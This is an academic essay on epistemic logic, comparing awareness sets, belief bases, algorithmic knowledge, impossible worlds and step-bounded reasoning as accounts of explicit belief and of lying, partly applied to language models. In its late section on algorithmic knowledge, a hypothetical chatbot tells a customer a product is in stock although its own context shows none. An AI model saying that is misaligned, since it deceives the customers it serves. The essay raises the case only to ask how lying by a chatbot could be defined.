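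B could also describe what a perfectly rational agent would believe. Smithies (2015) argues in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* that ideal rationality requires omniscience. On this view, a belief about logic gets its justification from the logical facts themselves, not from anyone's experience, reasoning or understanding. If the same is true of arithmetic, Mersenne had justification for believing that 2^67 − 1 is composite 259 years before Cole found the factors.

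Even if Smithies is right about this, a person can have a justification for a belief without holding it. An ideal reasoner who published Mersenne's list would have been lying, but whether Mersenne lied depends on what he actually believed.

#### Information without access

In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz follows Stalnaker in asking what the evidence against omniscience is. Suppose a man knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says he does not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, so he is missing a fact about the Fahrenheit scale. Apparent ignorance of a necessary truth can likewise be ignorance about words.

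Mersenne's mistake might then be that he did not know which claim the words "2^67 − 1 is prime" express. This would clear him of lying only if we changed the definition to require that a liar believe his sentence is untrue, rather than believe ¬σ.

Schwarz thinks this explanation does not cover the hard cases. Suppose a poor chess player makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate in two moves. Someone could explain the danger step by step, and no single step would be new to the player, who already knew how the pieces moved. Schwarz concludes that the player had the information but could not access it in the form needed to choose a move.

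This is a good defence of closure as a claim about information. It also explains why closure is wrong for lying. If the player had assured a friend that the move was safe, the player would have given bad advice but not lied, because the player could not use the information that made the advice wrong.

### The cost of closure

A better reasoner than Mersenne, perhaps a machine, would miss fewer consequences of its beliefs. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the omniscience problem looks different once we ask how much time and memory reasoning takes. Even for simple logics, it seems to take too much of both for any real agent to believe every consequence of its beliefs.

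Propositional logic has only atomic sentences and connectives such as "not", "and" and "or". For an agent's beliefs to be closed under logical consequence in this logic, the agent must in effect be able to decide whether any given conclusion follows from any given premises. A truth table settles the question, but each additional atomic sentence doubles the number of rows, so a table for 300 atomic sentences has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist for many formulas, but no one has published one that is fast for all of them.

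There is a technical reason to expect that no such shortcut exists. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, where "quick" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Propositional consequence is in coNP because a single row of the truth table in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false proves that the conclusion does not follow. It is also coNP-complete, which means that every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. A quick method for deciding consequence would therefore solve them all quickly and show that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

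Most researchers believe that P and NP are different. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described the question as still unsolved in late November 2026, although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished AI results too dangerous to release. If the majority is right, no system whose computing time is bounded in this way can have beliefs that are closed in general, whether it is a person, a conventional program or a language model. A language model runs each token through a fixed number of layers. It can do more work by writing out intermediate steps, but the number of steps it can write is limited.

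Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure, however slow, can decide validity for a logic with "all" and "some". Closure would therefore be unachievable for these richer logics even if P = NP.

These results concern the hardest cases and are compatible with an agent that gets nearly every everyday inference right. They also don't explain Mersenne's mistake. Mathematicians have had a provably fast test for primes since 2002, and a modern computer can factor a 21-digit number in well under a second, but Mersenne had neither the methods nor the machine. Two agents who accept the same axioms can thus differ widely in what they can conclude from them. *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026) builds this into the logic by attaching a budget to the belief and knowledge operators, which then describe what an agent can establish with given resources, including when it is in a rush. In this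 logic, Mersenne would not have believed that his number was composite, given a seventeenth-century budget.

### Neither omniscient nor incompetent

Logical omniscience is easy to remove if one does not mind losing other laws of knowledge too. A logician can list any sentences and stipulate that the agent believes only those. Halpern and Pucella study this approach and three subtler ones, including awareness sets and impossible worlds, and show that in their most permissive forms all four can represent an agent who knows any finite set of sentences. As a result, no axiom about knowledge remains valid. Only the laws of ordinary propositional logic do, and they would hold whatever the knowledge operator meant.

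A belief operator this weak would let liars excuse themselves by claiming they had missed an obvious conclusion. Suppose Zoe believes "there is a hen in the yard and the gate is shut", but tells her neighbour that there is no hen. When he accuses her of lying, she replies that she believed the conjunction but had not concluded that there was a hen. The logic allows this, but no one would accept it from a competent adult. A repair must therefore let agents miss some consequences of their beliefs, as Mersenne did, but not the obvious ones.

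Closing beliefs under easy steps only does not achieve this, because long proofs consist of easy steps. Multiplying Cole's factors by hand takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition, all of which Mersenne could do. If his beliefs were closed under each of these steps, they would be closed under the whole calculation, and he would again believe that the number was composite. The logic therefore has to limit how many easy steps an agent takes, even though there is no particular step at which a competent reasoner has to stop.

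## Separating explicit from implicit belief

Two belief operators can describe a reasoner who draws some conclusions and misses others. The standard operator B is still closed under logical consequence but now stands for implicit belief. A second operator, E, stands for explicit belief, which need not be closed. *In Praise of Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) takes the distinction from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who says an agent explicitly believes what it actively holds to be true and implicitly believes whatever follows from that.

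Suppose Marta, a hotel receptionist, believes that it is Tuesday (p) and that if it is Tuesday, the museum is closed (p → q), but has not put the two together to conclude that the museum is closed (q). In KD45 she believes q anyway. The four logics below give explicit belief (E) different truth conditions, and each has to make Ep and E(p → q) true and Eq false.

### What "explicit" can mean

An explicit belief can be a sentence the agent has stored, a belief it has ready for use, or an answer it produces when asked. People often have one without the others. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of a woman who knows the colour of her smartphone but isn't thinking about it while she reads a cookbook. She has stored the belief but is not using it. Conversely, Zoe has probably never considered whether there are fewer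 than a thousand hens in the yard, yet she could act on that belief at once.

Someone who answers a question correctly may not have known the answer before being asked. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) point out that most people who can say whether 97 is prime have to think first. The longer they take, the less likely they are to claim that they knew all along. Instead, they say that they worked it out and know it now.

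Lying requires a belief that is available to the speaker when she speaks. Suppose Marta tells a guest that the museum is open when it is closed that day. She isn't lying, even if she would have given the right answer had the guest first asked her what day it was, because that question would have given her a belief she did not yet have. A belief stored in memory is not enough either. A witness who has forgotten a meeting and denies that it took place is not lying, even if the memory comes back the next day.

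### Levesque's situations

In a logic that he published in 1984, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations. Unlike a possible world, a situation can be partial, which means that some atomic sentence is neither true nor false in it, or incoherent, which means that some atomic sentence is both. Truth and falsity therefore need separate clauses:

- ¬φ is true in a situation if φ is false there, and false if φ is true there.
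- "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- "φ or ψ" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.

The implication p → q is short for "not p, or q". Let S be the set of situations that the agent treats as possible. Then:

Eφ is true if and only if φ is true in every situation in S.

An agent implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every possible world that agrees with some situation in S on everything that situation settles. No possible world agrees with an incoherent situation, so incoherent situations don't affect implicit belief.

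Two situations are enough to represent Marta:

| Situation | Tuesday (p) | Museum closed (q) | If Tuesday, then closed (p → q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | true | true | true |
| s₂ | true and false | neither | true |

The implication is true in s₂ because p is both true and false there. Both p and p → q are true in s₁ and s₂, but q is not true in s₂, so Marta does not explicitly believe that the museum is closed. She believes it implicitly, because the only relevant possible world is the one matching s₁, where q is true.

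Modus ponens fails in this logic, but many other inferences still hold. An agent that explicitly believes "p and q" also explicitly believes p, so Zoe can no longer claim that she believed "there is a hen in the yard and the gate is shut" without believing that there was a hen in the yard. An agent that explicitly believes p and q separately also explicitly believes their conjunction, and one that explicitly believes p also explicitly believes "p or q". Explicit belief is closed under a relevance logic, in which premises and conclusion must share some subject matter. A contradiction therefore does not entail everything, and an agent can miss a tautology such as "there is a hen or there isn't".

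The weaker closure can also be much faster to compute. If the premise and conclusion are both in conjunctive normal form (a series of "or" clauses joined by "and"), one only has to check that every clause of the conclusion contains all the parts of some clause of the premise. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, describe how a database could use Levesque's logic in this way. The database would answer quickly and never incorrectly, but it would miss some consequences of the information it stored.

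The logic is less convincing as an account of why people miss consequences. Marta can fail to conclude q only if S contains an incoherent situation, because in any situation where p is true and not also false, the implication can be true only if q is. It follows that she explicitly believes "the museum is closed, or it both is and isn't Tuesday", which is not a thought a tired receptionist has. The limits on her reasoning are also odd, since she can manage arbitrarily long chains of steps with "and" and "or" but not a single modus ponens.

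### Awareness sets

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. They also proposed a second logic, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it, and published the full version in 1988. It keeps possible worlds and the accessibility relation R, and adds an awareness set A(w), the set of sentences that the agent is aware of at w:

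Eφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every v such that wRv, and φ is in A(w).

Explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness. Suppose that in all of Marta's accessible worlds it is Tuesday (p) and the museum is closed (q). If her awareness set contains p and p → q but not q, she believes p and p → q explicitly but q only implicitly.

Fagin and Halpern allow an agent to be aware of any set of sentences. Schipper (2014) notes in *Awareness* that the set might contain "φ and ψ" but not "ψ and φ", which could help to describe people who read search results from the top and stop early. Economists usually require agents to be aware of a sentence exactly when they are aware of every atomic sentence in it, and to make no errors in reasoning about what they can conceive of. Unawareness then means lacking a concept or, as Elliott (2018) puts it in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, being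 unable to entertain a proposition. This fits the case of William III, who could have no beliefs about nuclear war.

The economists' reading does not fit Marta's case. She believes that if it is Tuesday, the museum is closed, so she can entertain the idea that the museum is closed (q). On this reading, q is therefore in her awareness set, and since she believes it implicitly, she also believes it explicitly. Giordani notes in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* that a weaker condition is enough. Explicit belief is closed under modus ponens as long as anyone aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts.

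The awareness set can therefore represent Marta only if it is narrower than the set of sentences she can consider. It could, for example, contain only the sentences whose truth she has worked out. Kubono and Tojo report that the literature distinguishes "awareness of" from "awareness that" in roughly this way.

#### Why explicit beliefs stay consistent

With an awareness set, explicit beliefs need not be closed under logical consequence, but they must still be consistent. This is because they are a subset of implicit beliefs, which are all true in every accessible world, and axiom D guarantees that there is at least one such world. Halpern and Pucella prove that consistency is the only restriction left. Every valid sentence about explicit belief in these models follows from propositional logic and an axiom that forbids explicit belief in sentences that cannot all be true together.

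Awareness logic rules out explicit belief in a contradictory set of claims even when the agent could not notice the contradiction. Suppose Marta saw the museum open on Monday and now sincerely believes that it is open today. Her three beliefs, p, p → q and ¬q, are never all true in one world, so the logic does not allow her to hold them all explicitly. Giordani's example is Gottlob Frege, who built his system of arithmetic on Basic Law V, a principle from which Bertrand Russell later derived a contradiction. Awareness logic implies that Frege never explicitly believed this axiom.

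Dropping D does not help, because an agent with no accessible worlds implicitly believes everything and so explicitly believes every sentence in its awareness set. Frege would have believed Law V, but also every other sentence he was aware of, including ones he firmly rejected.

### Belief bases

Lorini complains that the usual models never explain where an agent's accessible worlds come from. His logic starts instead from a belief base, a list of the sentences that the agent holds, and works out the worlds from the list. In its simplest form it has these two clauses:

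Eφ is true if and only if φ is in the agent's belief base.

Bφ is true if and only if φ is true in every possible state in which all the sentences in the base are true.

"Possible" here means compatible with the common ground, the information all the agents share. Marta's base contains p and p → q. In every state where both are true, q is also true, so she implicitly believes q even though it is not in her base. In Lorini's version, both agents have p in their bases, but the implication is in the common ground instead. They also implicitly believe q without having it in their bases.

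The implicit operator B obeys K, D and N. The only axiom linking explicit to implicit belief is Eφ → Bφ, and holding one explicit belief never requires holding another. The list of explicit beliefs can therefore contain "there is a hen and the gate is shut" without containing "there is a hen", so Zoe can use her bad excuse again.

Lorini secures D by requiring that at least one possible state fits each agent's base. This would again exclude Frege and the mistaken Marta, but dropping the requirement has milder consequences here. Marta's base would contain p, p → q and ¬q. No state would fit it, so she would implicitly believe everything, but she would still explicitly believe only those three sentences.

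Kurt Konolige proposed a different use of belief bases in 1986. In his system, an agent has a base and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, and it believes whatever it can derive from the base with those rules. A rule that takes "φ and ψ" to φ deals with Zoe's excuse. But if Marta has modus ponens as a rule, she believes q and everything else she could derive by applying the rule repeatedly, however long the chain. If she lacks the rule, she can't apply it even once.

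### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern and colleagues define explicit knowledge by what an agent can compute. They divide the agent's state into local data d, such as the cards a blackjack player has seen, and a local algorithm, the procedure that the player uses to decide what to do. A novice and an expert can have seen the same cards and still know different things. Given a sentence and the data, the procedure answers "Yes", "No" or "?". The truth condition is:

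Eφ is true if and only if the agent's procedure answers "Yes" to φ, given d.

"No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that it knows φ is false. "?" means that it cannot work out whether it knows φ. Marta's data could be the sentences p and p → q, and her procedure could be to answer "Yes" to any sentence in her data and "?" to everything else. She would then answer "?" to q, so she would not explicitly know it. A procedure that also tried one application of modus ponens before answering "?" would answer "Yes" to q.

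The procedure has to be part of the agent's state, as Halpern and colleagues argue. Suppose one procedure always answers "Yes" and another always answers "No". For any yes-or-no question, one of them is right. Anyone could carry out either procedure, but that doesn't give them knowledge unless they know which one to use.

The definition does not require the answers to be correct, so Halpern and colleagues accept that it really describes belief. They call a procedure sound if it answers "Yes" only to sentences the agent implicitly knows and "No" only to sentences it does not. In their system, whatever an agent implicitly knows is true, so a sound procedure is never mistaken about the world. Halpern and Pucella state the same condition for models like Zoe's, in which the actual world need not be accessible.

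A sound procedure defines an awareness set if we count the agent as aware of φ exactly when the procedure answers "Yes" or "No" to it. If the answer is "Yes", the agent is aware of φ and, by soundness, implicitly knows it. Conversely, if the agent is aware of φ and implicitly knows it, the answer cannot be "No", so it must be "Yes". Explicit knowledge is therefore implicit knowledge plus awareness, as Fagin and Halpern defined it.

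### Where the awareness set comes from

This result matters because critics often complain that awareness logic stipulates what it should explain. In the model, Marta doesn't believe q because a logician left q out of her awareness set. Halpern and Pucella accept that anyone who uses such a model has to explain where the set comes from, and they demand the same kind of explanation from those who use the other approaches.

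Giordani argues that the definition fails even with a well-chosen awareness set. A mathematician who accepts some axioms and wonders whether a certain sentence follows from them must be aware of that sentence. If it does follow, she implicitly believes it, so by definition she explicitly believes it too and could not still be wondering. Giordani also objects that implicit belief was supposed to be what follows from explicit belief, but in awareness models an agent can implicitly believe an atomic sentence that is outside its awareness set and that none of its explicit beliefs supports.

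Sometimes it is enough to stipulate the awareness set. In an example from Halpern and Pucella, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice doesn't know or care how Eve would do it, so she can use a model in which Eve is aware of the message in some worlds and not in others, and assign a probability to each group. The awareness set then records the outcome of a computation without its details, but the question in Marta's case is entirely about those details.

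Other logics derive awareness from something more basic. In Lorini and Song's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, an agent is aware of an atomic sentence if it occurs somewhere in the agent's belief base. This answers the objection that the economists' kind of awareness is merely stipulated. It also makes Marta aware of q, because q occurs in p → q. She still doesn't explicitly believe q, because q itself is not in her belief base, so awareness no longer separates explicit from implicit belief. Giordani's own logic also takes explicit belief as basic and defines implicit belief as whatever follows from all the agent's explicit beliefs together.

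Kubono and Tojo keep awareness as a basic notion but change its role. Two students have to say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Both have learned the theorems they need, but the second is not thinking of the exterior angle theorem, so she misses an intermediate result and cannot finish the proof. The answer still follows from what she has learned, and she is aware of it because the question mentions it, so under Fagin and Halpern's definition she explicitly knows it.

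Kubono and Tojo address this by making worlds indistinguishable to a person when they differ only in something she is unaware of. A student who is not thinking of the intermediate result cannot tell the actual world from one in which only that result is false. In that second world the proof is not available, so she cannot tell it from a third world, in which the angle is not 30 degrees. Explicit knowledge requires truth in every world reachable through such a chain, so she does not explicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees. This accounts for people who are not thinking of a premise, but not for Marta, who has both premises in mind and misses the step. They deliberately leave failures like hers aside.

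### Lying with explicit belief

Replacing both beliefs in the definition of lying with explicit ones gives:

LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ E_a ¬σ ∧ I_a E_b σ

Sincere communication now requires E_a σ, and bullshit requires that the speaker explicitly believe neither σ nor ¬σ. Suppose Marta tells a guest that the museum is open because she thinks it is. In KD45 she is lying. If explicit beliefs are the sentences on a list, hers contains "the museum is open" but not "the museum is closed", so she is sincere. Mersenne is also sincere about his number, provided that his list is allowed to be inconsistent. The man who guesses at the sudoku has neither answer on his list, so his guess correctly counts as bullshit.

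Awareness logic does worse when applied to lying, because the definition of lying concerns only sentences that the speaker utters, and people can normally consider what they are saying. Anyone who can consider σ can also consider ¬σ, a symmetry that Schipper calls natural. If awareness is the ability to consider a sentence, the speaker's awareness set therefore contains both σ and ¬σ, and explicit belief in either is the same as implicit belief. Marta and Mersenne again count as liars, and the student who tosses a coin over a long formula again counts as sincere whenever the formula is a tautology.

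With the narrower kind of awareness, q can be missing from Marta's awareness set, in which case she is not lying. But she cannot be sincere either, because she cannot explicitly believe ¬q when it is false in all her accessible worlds. Her honest mistake and Mersenne's therefore both count as bullshit.

Some, but not all, theorems about lying still hold after the change. The table assumes that communication and intention keep their old axioms, that implicit belief satisfies D in the awareness logic, and that the awareness set can be any set of sentences.

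| Result | Levesque | Awareness set | Belief base | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lie is sincere | Lost | Kept | Kept if the base must be consistent | Kept if sound |
| Nobody can lie on a tautology | Lost | Kept | Kept if the base must be consistent | Kept if sound |
| Two lies make a lie on the conjunction | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Liars believe that they are lying | Cannot be stated | Lost | Lost | Lost |
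| Communicating a tautology is always sincere | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Losing the last result is an improvement, and so is losing the second, because someone who wrongly concludes that a long tautology is false can then lie by calling it true. Awareness logic keeps the second result for every tautology, however long, so it cannot describe this lie.

Losing the third result matters, because a job applicant who lies about typing and about technical writing can now claim both skills together without lying, if he has no explicit belief about the conjunction. The economists' condition on awareness restores the result, since anyone aware of both parts is aware of the whole. It also makes a blind guess sincere again if the guess happens to be a tautology about things the guesser is aware of.

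The fourth result fails because an agent's explicit beliefs need not include beliefs about those beliefs. Levesque's logic cannot express beliefs about beliefs at all. In the algorithmic version, an agent implicitly knows what its procedure outputs, but the procedure need not output "Yes" when the question is about its own outputs. This seems right for people who lie out of habit without thinking about it.

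### What could play these roles in a neural network

A text leaves most questions open and can contradict itself, so it looks more like one of Levesque's situations than like a possible world. But one would still have to specify which situations a language model treats as possible, and that is no easier than specifying which worlds are accessible to it.

There is a more natural candidate for awareness. Kubono and Tojo suggest that in an artificial system it could be the information currently in focus, which in a language model might be what the context mentions. This would supply the awareness filter, but the accessible worlds that define implicit belief would still be missing. The model's implicit beliefs would also have to be consistent, or it would explicitly believe everything in its awareness set.

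The context is a finite list of sentences, so it could also serve as a belief base, but a model can process a sentence without accepting it. The context may contain a nursery rhyme, a user's false claim or two documents that disagree. The weights hold far more information, but not as a list of sentences.

The algorithmic version is the easiest to apply. The weights can serve as the procedure and the context as the local data, and the sentence can be posed as a question at the end of the context. We don't need to specify any worlds, and anyone can observe the answer. But an instruction to reason step by step could count as part of the data or the procedure. Halpern and colleagues face the same problem with cryptographic keys and conclude that the right division depends on the application.

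Algorithmic knowledge is easy to apply, but Halpern and colleagues note that it has no interesting properties of its own without constraints on the procedure. We can't infer from a "Yes" to "p and q" how the procedure will answer p or "q and p", because it may respond to the form of a sentence as well as to its meaning. If we define a language model's beliefs this way, each belief is relative to a particular wording.

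Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, extend the framework to random procedures that may be wrong, and treat a "Yes" as evidence that the sentence is true. But to apply the definition of lying, we need to know whether the model believes the sentence.

Lying raises a further difficulty because a chatbot's reply to a question is already an act of communication, whereas agents in Halpern and colleagues' framework query their own procedure to decide what to do. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to tell customers that a product is in stock, although the stock list in the chatbot's context shows none. A customer asks, and the chatbot answers "Yes". If that answer determines what the chatbot believes, it was sincere, and no chatbot could ever lie in reply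 to a direct question. To find out whether the chatbot lied, one needs evidence of its belief other than the answer itself.

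## Impossible worlds and limited steps of reasoning

Suppose someone asks Marta whether she believes each of three sentences. She may say "Yes" to "it is Tuesday" (p) and to "if it is Tuesday, the museum is closed" (p → q), but not to "the museum is closed" (q). In every possible world where the first two sentences are true, the third is true too. One response is to add impossible worlds, where the first two are true and the third is not, and to define belief using both kinds of world.

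In 1962 Hintikka defended closure by reinterpreting the operator. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, Hintikka (1989) instead calls it "obviously mistaken" to assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. He proposed worlds that seem possible to the agent but that logic rules out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, some philosophers define such worlds as ways things could not have been, and others as worlds where the laws of logic fail. Veikko Rantala's 1982 version is the simplest to work with.

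### Worlds that are lists

Rantala's models contain both possible and impossible worlds. In a possible world, "not" and "and" work as usual. In an impossible world, the model gives every sentence its truth value directly, whatever the values of its parts. An impossible world is therefore just a list of the sentences that count as true there, and "p and q" can be on the list when p is not. With E for explicit belief, the clause is:

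Eφ is true at a possible world w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w, possible or impossible.

A sentence is still valid if it is true at every possible world of every model. Adding impossible worlds therefore changes what agents believe, but not the logic of sentences about other things, such as hens and museums.

| World | Kind | Sentences true there |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | possible | p, q and everything that follows from them |
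| v₂ | impossible | p and p → q only |
| v₃ | impossible | p, p → q and ¬q only |
| v₄ | impossible | p and ¬p only |

Suppose v₁ and v₂ are accessible to Marta. Both p and p → q are true in each, so she believes them. She does not believe q, because it is not on the list for v₂. She also does not hold the odd belief, required by Levesque's logic, that either the museum is closed or it both is and isn't Tuesday.

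If only v₃ is accessible, the model describes the case in which Marta saw the museum open on Monday and thinks it is open today. Awareness logic could not represent her holding these three beliefs together. An agent with access only to v₄ believes p and believes ¬p. It does not believe "p and ¬p", because that sentence is not on the list, and its inconsistent beliefs do not make it believe everything else. Frege can therefore believe Basic Law V and still reject other claims.

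An agent can have contradictory beliefs only if every world accessible to it is impossible. If even one is possible, all the agent's beliefs are true together in that world, so they are consistent.

### Choosing the impossible worlds

A critic can again ask why a model contains these worlds and not others. Halpern and Pucella suggest listing the questions that interest the agent, making one world for each combination of answers, and removing the worlds that a simple test can exclude. An agent who wonders which of k numbers are prime starts with 2^k worlds. Only one of them is possible, since arithmetic settles every question, but the agent cannot tell which one. A simple test might establish that 3 is prime but not that 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. With more computation, the agent can remove more worlds.

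The recipe works well for Mersenne. There are 55 prime exponents up to 257, so he starts with 2^55 worlds. Only one of these agrees with his published list, and it is impossible because 2^67 − 1 is prime there but is actually composite. If that is his only accessible world, he believes 2^67 − 1 is prime and does not believe it is composite, so he is sincere. Awareness logic could at best leave him with no opinion on whether the number is prime.

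Contradictory worlds can arise in the same way. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members from playing. The rules produce an unintended contradiction in every world where some woman is both a student and a faculty member.

### What unrestricted worlds cost

If any list of sentences can be a world, then for any two different sentences there is a world where the first is true and the second is not, so believing one sentence never implies believing another. Zoe can once more claim that she believed "there is a hen and the gate is shut" without believing that there was a hen. Bjerring adds in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that the worlds no longer explain anything about what a sentence means, because the set of worlds where a sentence is true is just the set of lists that contain it.

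The overlap between sincerity and lying also returns. Suppose Marta remembers the museum as open, has just read that it is closed, and explicitly believes both. She tells a guest that it is open and wants him to believe her. She believes both what she says and its negation, so her statement is both sincere and a lie. This overlap affects only statements that she believes along with their negations. In KD45 without axiom D, one such pair of beliefs would have made every statement she wanted others to believe both sincere and a lie.

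One could instead require impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, much as Levesque's situations do. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, object that agents would still draw every conclusion the weaker logic allows, however long the proof. They also point out that a program that searches for classical proofs uses classical rules, yet falls short of omniscience because it runs out of time and memory.

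### Bjerring's impossibility result

A more natural compromise is to allow only worlds whose impossibility is hard to see. Bjerring quotes a letter in which the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he reasoned about subtly impossible situations and rejected those that led to blatant impossibilities, but did not understand the distinction between subtle and blatant ones.

Bjerring defines a set of sentences as blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of an inference rule produces a sentence and its negation. The list for v₃ is blatantly inconsistent because one use of modus ponens on p and p → q gives q, which contradicts ¬q. The set containing p, r, p → (r → q) and ¬q is only subtly inconsistent, because reaching q takes two uses of modus ponens.

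He then proves that no collection of worlds can meet all three of these conditions:

- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- Every world is complete, so that for each sentence either it or its negation is true there.
- No world contains a blatant inconsistency.

The proof takes any world that meets the last two conditions and shows that it must be possible:

1. By completeness, the world contains φ or ¬φ. It cannot contain both, since that would be a blatant inconsistency. So "not" works normally.
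2. Suppose the world contains φ → ψ and φ but not ψ. By completeness it contains ¬ψ. One use of modus ponens gives ψ, so the world is blatantly inconsistent. This case cannot arise.
3. Suppose the world does not contain φ → ψ. By completeness it contains ¬(φ → ψ). Bjerring allows agents to infer φ and ¬ψ from this in one step, since a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part false. The world therefore cannot contain ¬φ or ψ.
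4. So "not" and "if … then" follow their truth tables throughout the world. The other connectives can be defined from these two, so ordinary logic can make every sentence in the world true at once. The world is possible after all.

Dropping completeness avoids this result. The four sentences p, r, p → (r → q) and ¬q can then form a world on their own, and this world is impossible but not blatantly so. However, an agent with access only to this world still misses an obvious conclusion, because it believes p and p → (r → q) but not r → q.

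To rule out Zoe's excuse, one would have to require that whatever follows in one easy step from the sentences in a world is also true in that world. This would bring back full closure, even for incomplete worlds, for the same reason as with Mersenne's multiplication. Each line of a proof follows in one step from sentences already true in the world, so every line, including the conclusion, is true there. Rasmussen (2015) shows in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* that awareness sets have the same problem.

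In later work, Jago accepted that agents who are not omniscient must miss some easy consequences, but denied that anyone can say which. As Solaki (2017) explains in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, Jago ranks impossible worlds by the length of the shortest proof that exposes their contradictions, and lets agents consider those that rank high enough. The cutoff is vague, like the number of grains that make a heap, so it is never definite that an agent has missed a particular easy consequence.

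Solaki takes a good counterexample from Bjerring and Skipper's earlier work. In it, an agent knows only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens once. The only easy consequence of what it knows is p₂. If the agent must miss an easy consequence, we can therefore say that it misses p₂.

### Counting steps of reasoning

Rasmussen concludes that a logic must describe the process of reasoning as well as its end point. An agent that knows the premises and the rule should be able to reach the conclusion if it has enough resources, but its knowledge should not be closed under that rule. His logic therefore has an operator for each inference rule, marked with the resources the rule uses. If Marta knows p and p → q, it follows only that she knows q after some application of modus ponens, which uses the resources assigned to that rule.

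One of Rasmussen's axioms combines the results of two stretches of reasoning, either of which may contain no steps. Suppose Marta does not know q now but will know it after one step. Taken literally, the axiom implies that after this step she both knows q and does not know it. Solaki also finds the axiom invalid, using a different counterexample, and restricts it to claims about what the agent does know.

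Rasmussen gave only axioms. Bjerring and Skipper supply models, and count steps without recording which rule the agent used. They write ⟨n⟩ for "after some n steps of reasoning", where n is the number of steps that the agent can take easily. For explicit belief, the truth condition amounts to this:

⟨n⟩Eφ is true at w if and only if, for every world accessible from w, φ follows from the sentences true there in at most n steps.

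Formally, they replace each accessible impossible world with a longer list of sentences, which keeps all the old ones and adds only some that follow from them within n steps. A possible world stays as it is, since it already contains everything that follows from its sentences.

In the model with v₁ and v₂, Marta does not believe q, but ⟨1⟩Eq is true because q is already true in v₁ and can be derived in v₂ with one use of modus ponens. If an agent can reach p in one step and p → q in two, it can reach q in four, because the steps add up and modus ponens takes one more. The chaining argument no longer yields omniscience, because an agent believes a conclusion only once it has drawn it.

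#### Contradictions

An earlier version of Bjerring and Skipper's logic banned lists that contain both a sentence and its negation. This kept "no lie is sincere" true, but Solaki noticed that it also blocked simple inferences. The Marta who thinks the museum is open has the mistaken belief ¬q on her list, so she could never add q, although it follows from her other beliefs by one step of modus ponens. The published version drops the ban, so she can infer q. She then believes both q and ¬q, and Bjerring and Skipper leave open what she should do about it.

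#### Where to stop

Solaki also asks why n steps should be easy and n + 1 too many. Bjerring and Skipper had already answered that it depends on the agent, since an inference that is trivial for a logician may not be for a first-year student. Solaki replaces the fixed limit on steps with limits on time and memory. In one example, an agent has 5 units of time and 10 of memory. Removing a double negation takes 3 units of time and 1 of memory, while modus ponens and joining two sentences with "and" take 2 of each. An agent that knows ¬¬φ and φ → ψ can derive φ and then ψ, but has no time left to derive "φ and ψ". Solaki invented the figures for each rule as an illustration and leaves the real ones to empirical research.

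#### Searching for a proof

More seriously, n measures the length of a proof, not the work of finding it. Multiplying Cole's factors is a short proof that 2^67 − 1 is composite. If n is a few hundred, a logic that counts single steps of multiplication and addition implies that Mersenne could reach this conclusion within his limit. He could have checked the proof in an afternoon, but he had no practical way to find it. The problem is harder to see when n is small, because there are few short chains to search, but the number of chains grows very quickly with length. A realistic limit would also have to count the steps spent on failed attempts.

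### What changes with credences

Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches to avoiding logical omniscience. In their most permissive forms, all four can describe the same agents. For awareness sets, this depends on using a model in which the agent has no accessible worlds, so that the awareness set alone determines what the agent explicitly believes.

The trick fails once the agent has credences. These come from probabilities over accessible worlds, so there must be at least one accessible world. Credences in an awareness model then obey all the ordinary laws of probability. Logically equivalent sentences have equal credence, even if the agent cannot see that they are equivalent, and the credences in φ and ¬φ add to 1. Halpern and Pucella find this reasonable for objective probabilities but not for the agent's own view of them.

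Impossible worlds allow a much wider range of credences. Suppose Marta gives v₁ a probability of 0.7 and v₂ a probability of 0.3. Her credences in p and in p → q are both 1. Her credence in q is 0.7, because q is true only in v₁, and her credence in ¬q is 0, because ¬q is true in neither world, so the two add up to only 0.7. If we replace v₂ with a world whose list contains both q and ¬q, they add up to 1.3. Halpern and Pucella prove that the credences themselves need only lie between 0 and 1.

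This matters for any system that reports credences one at a time. If we ask a language model how likely a claim is, and separately how likely its negation is, the way it computes the two answers does not guarantee that they add up to 1. If they don't, an awareness model cannot represent the system's credences. An impossible-worlds model can, but it would fit any other pair of numbers equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that the system has credences in any useful sense.

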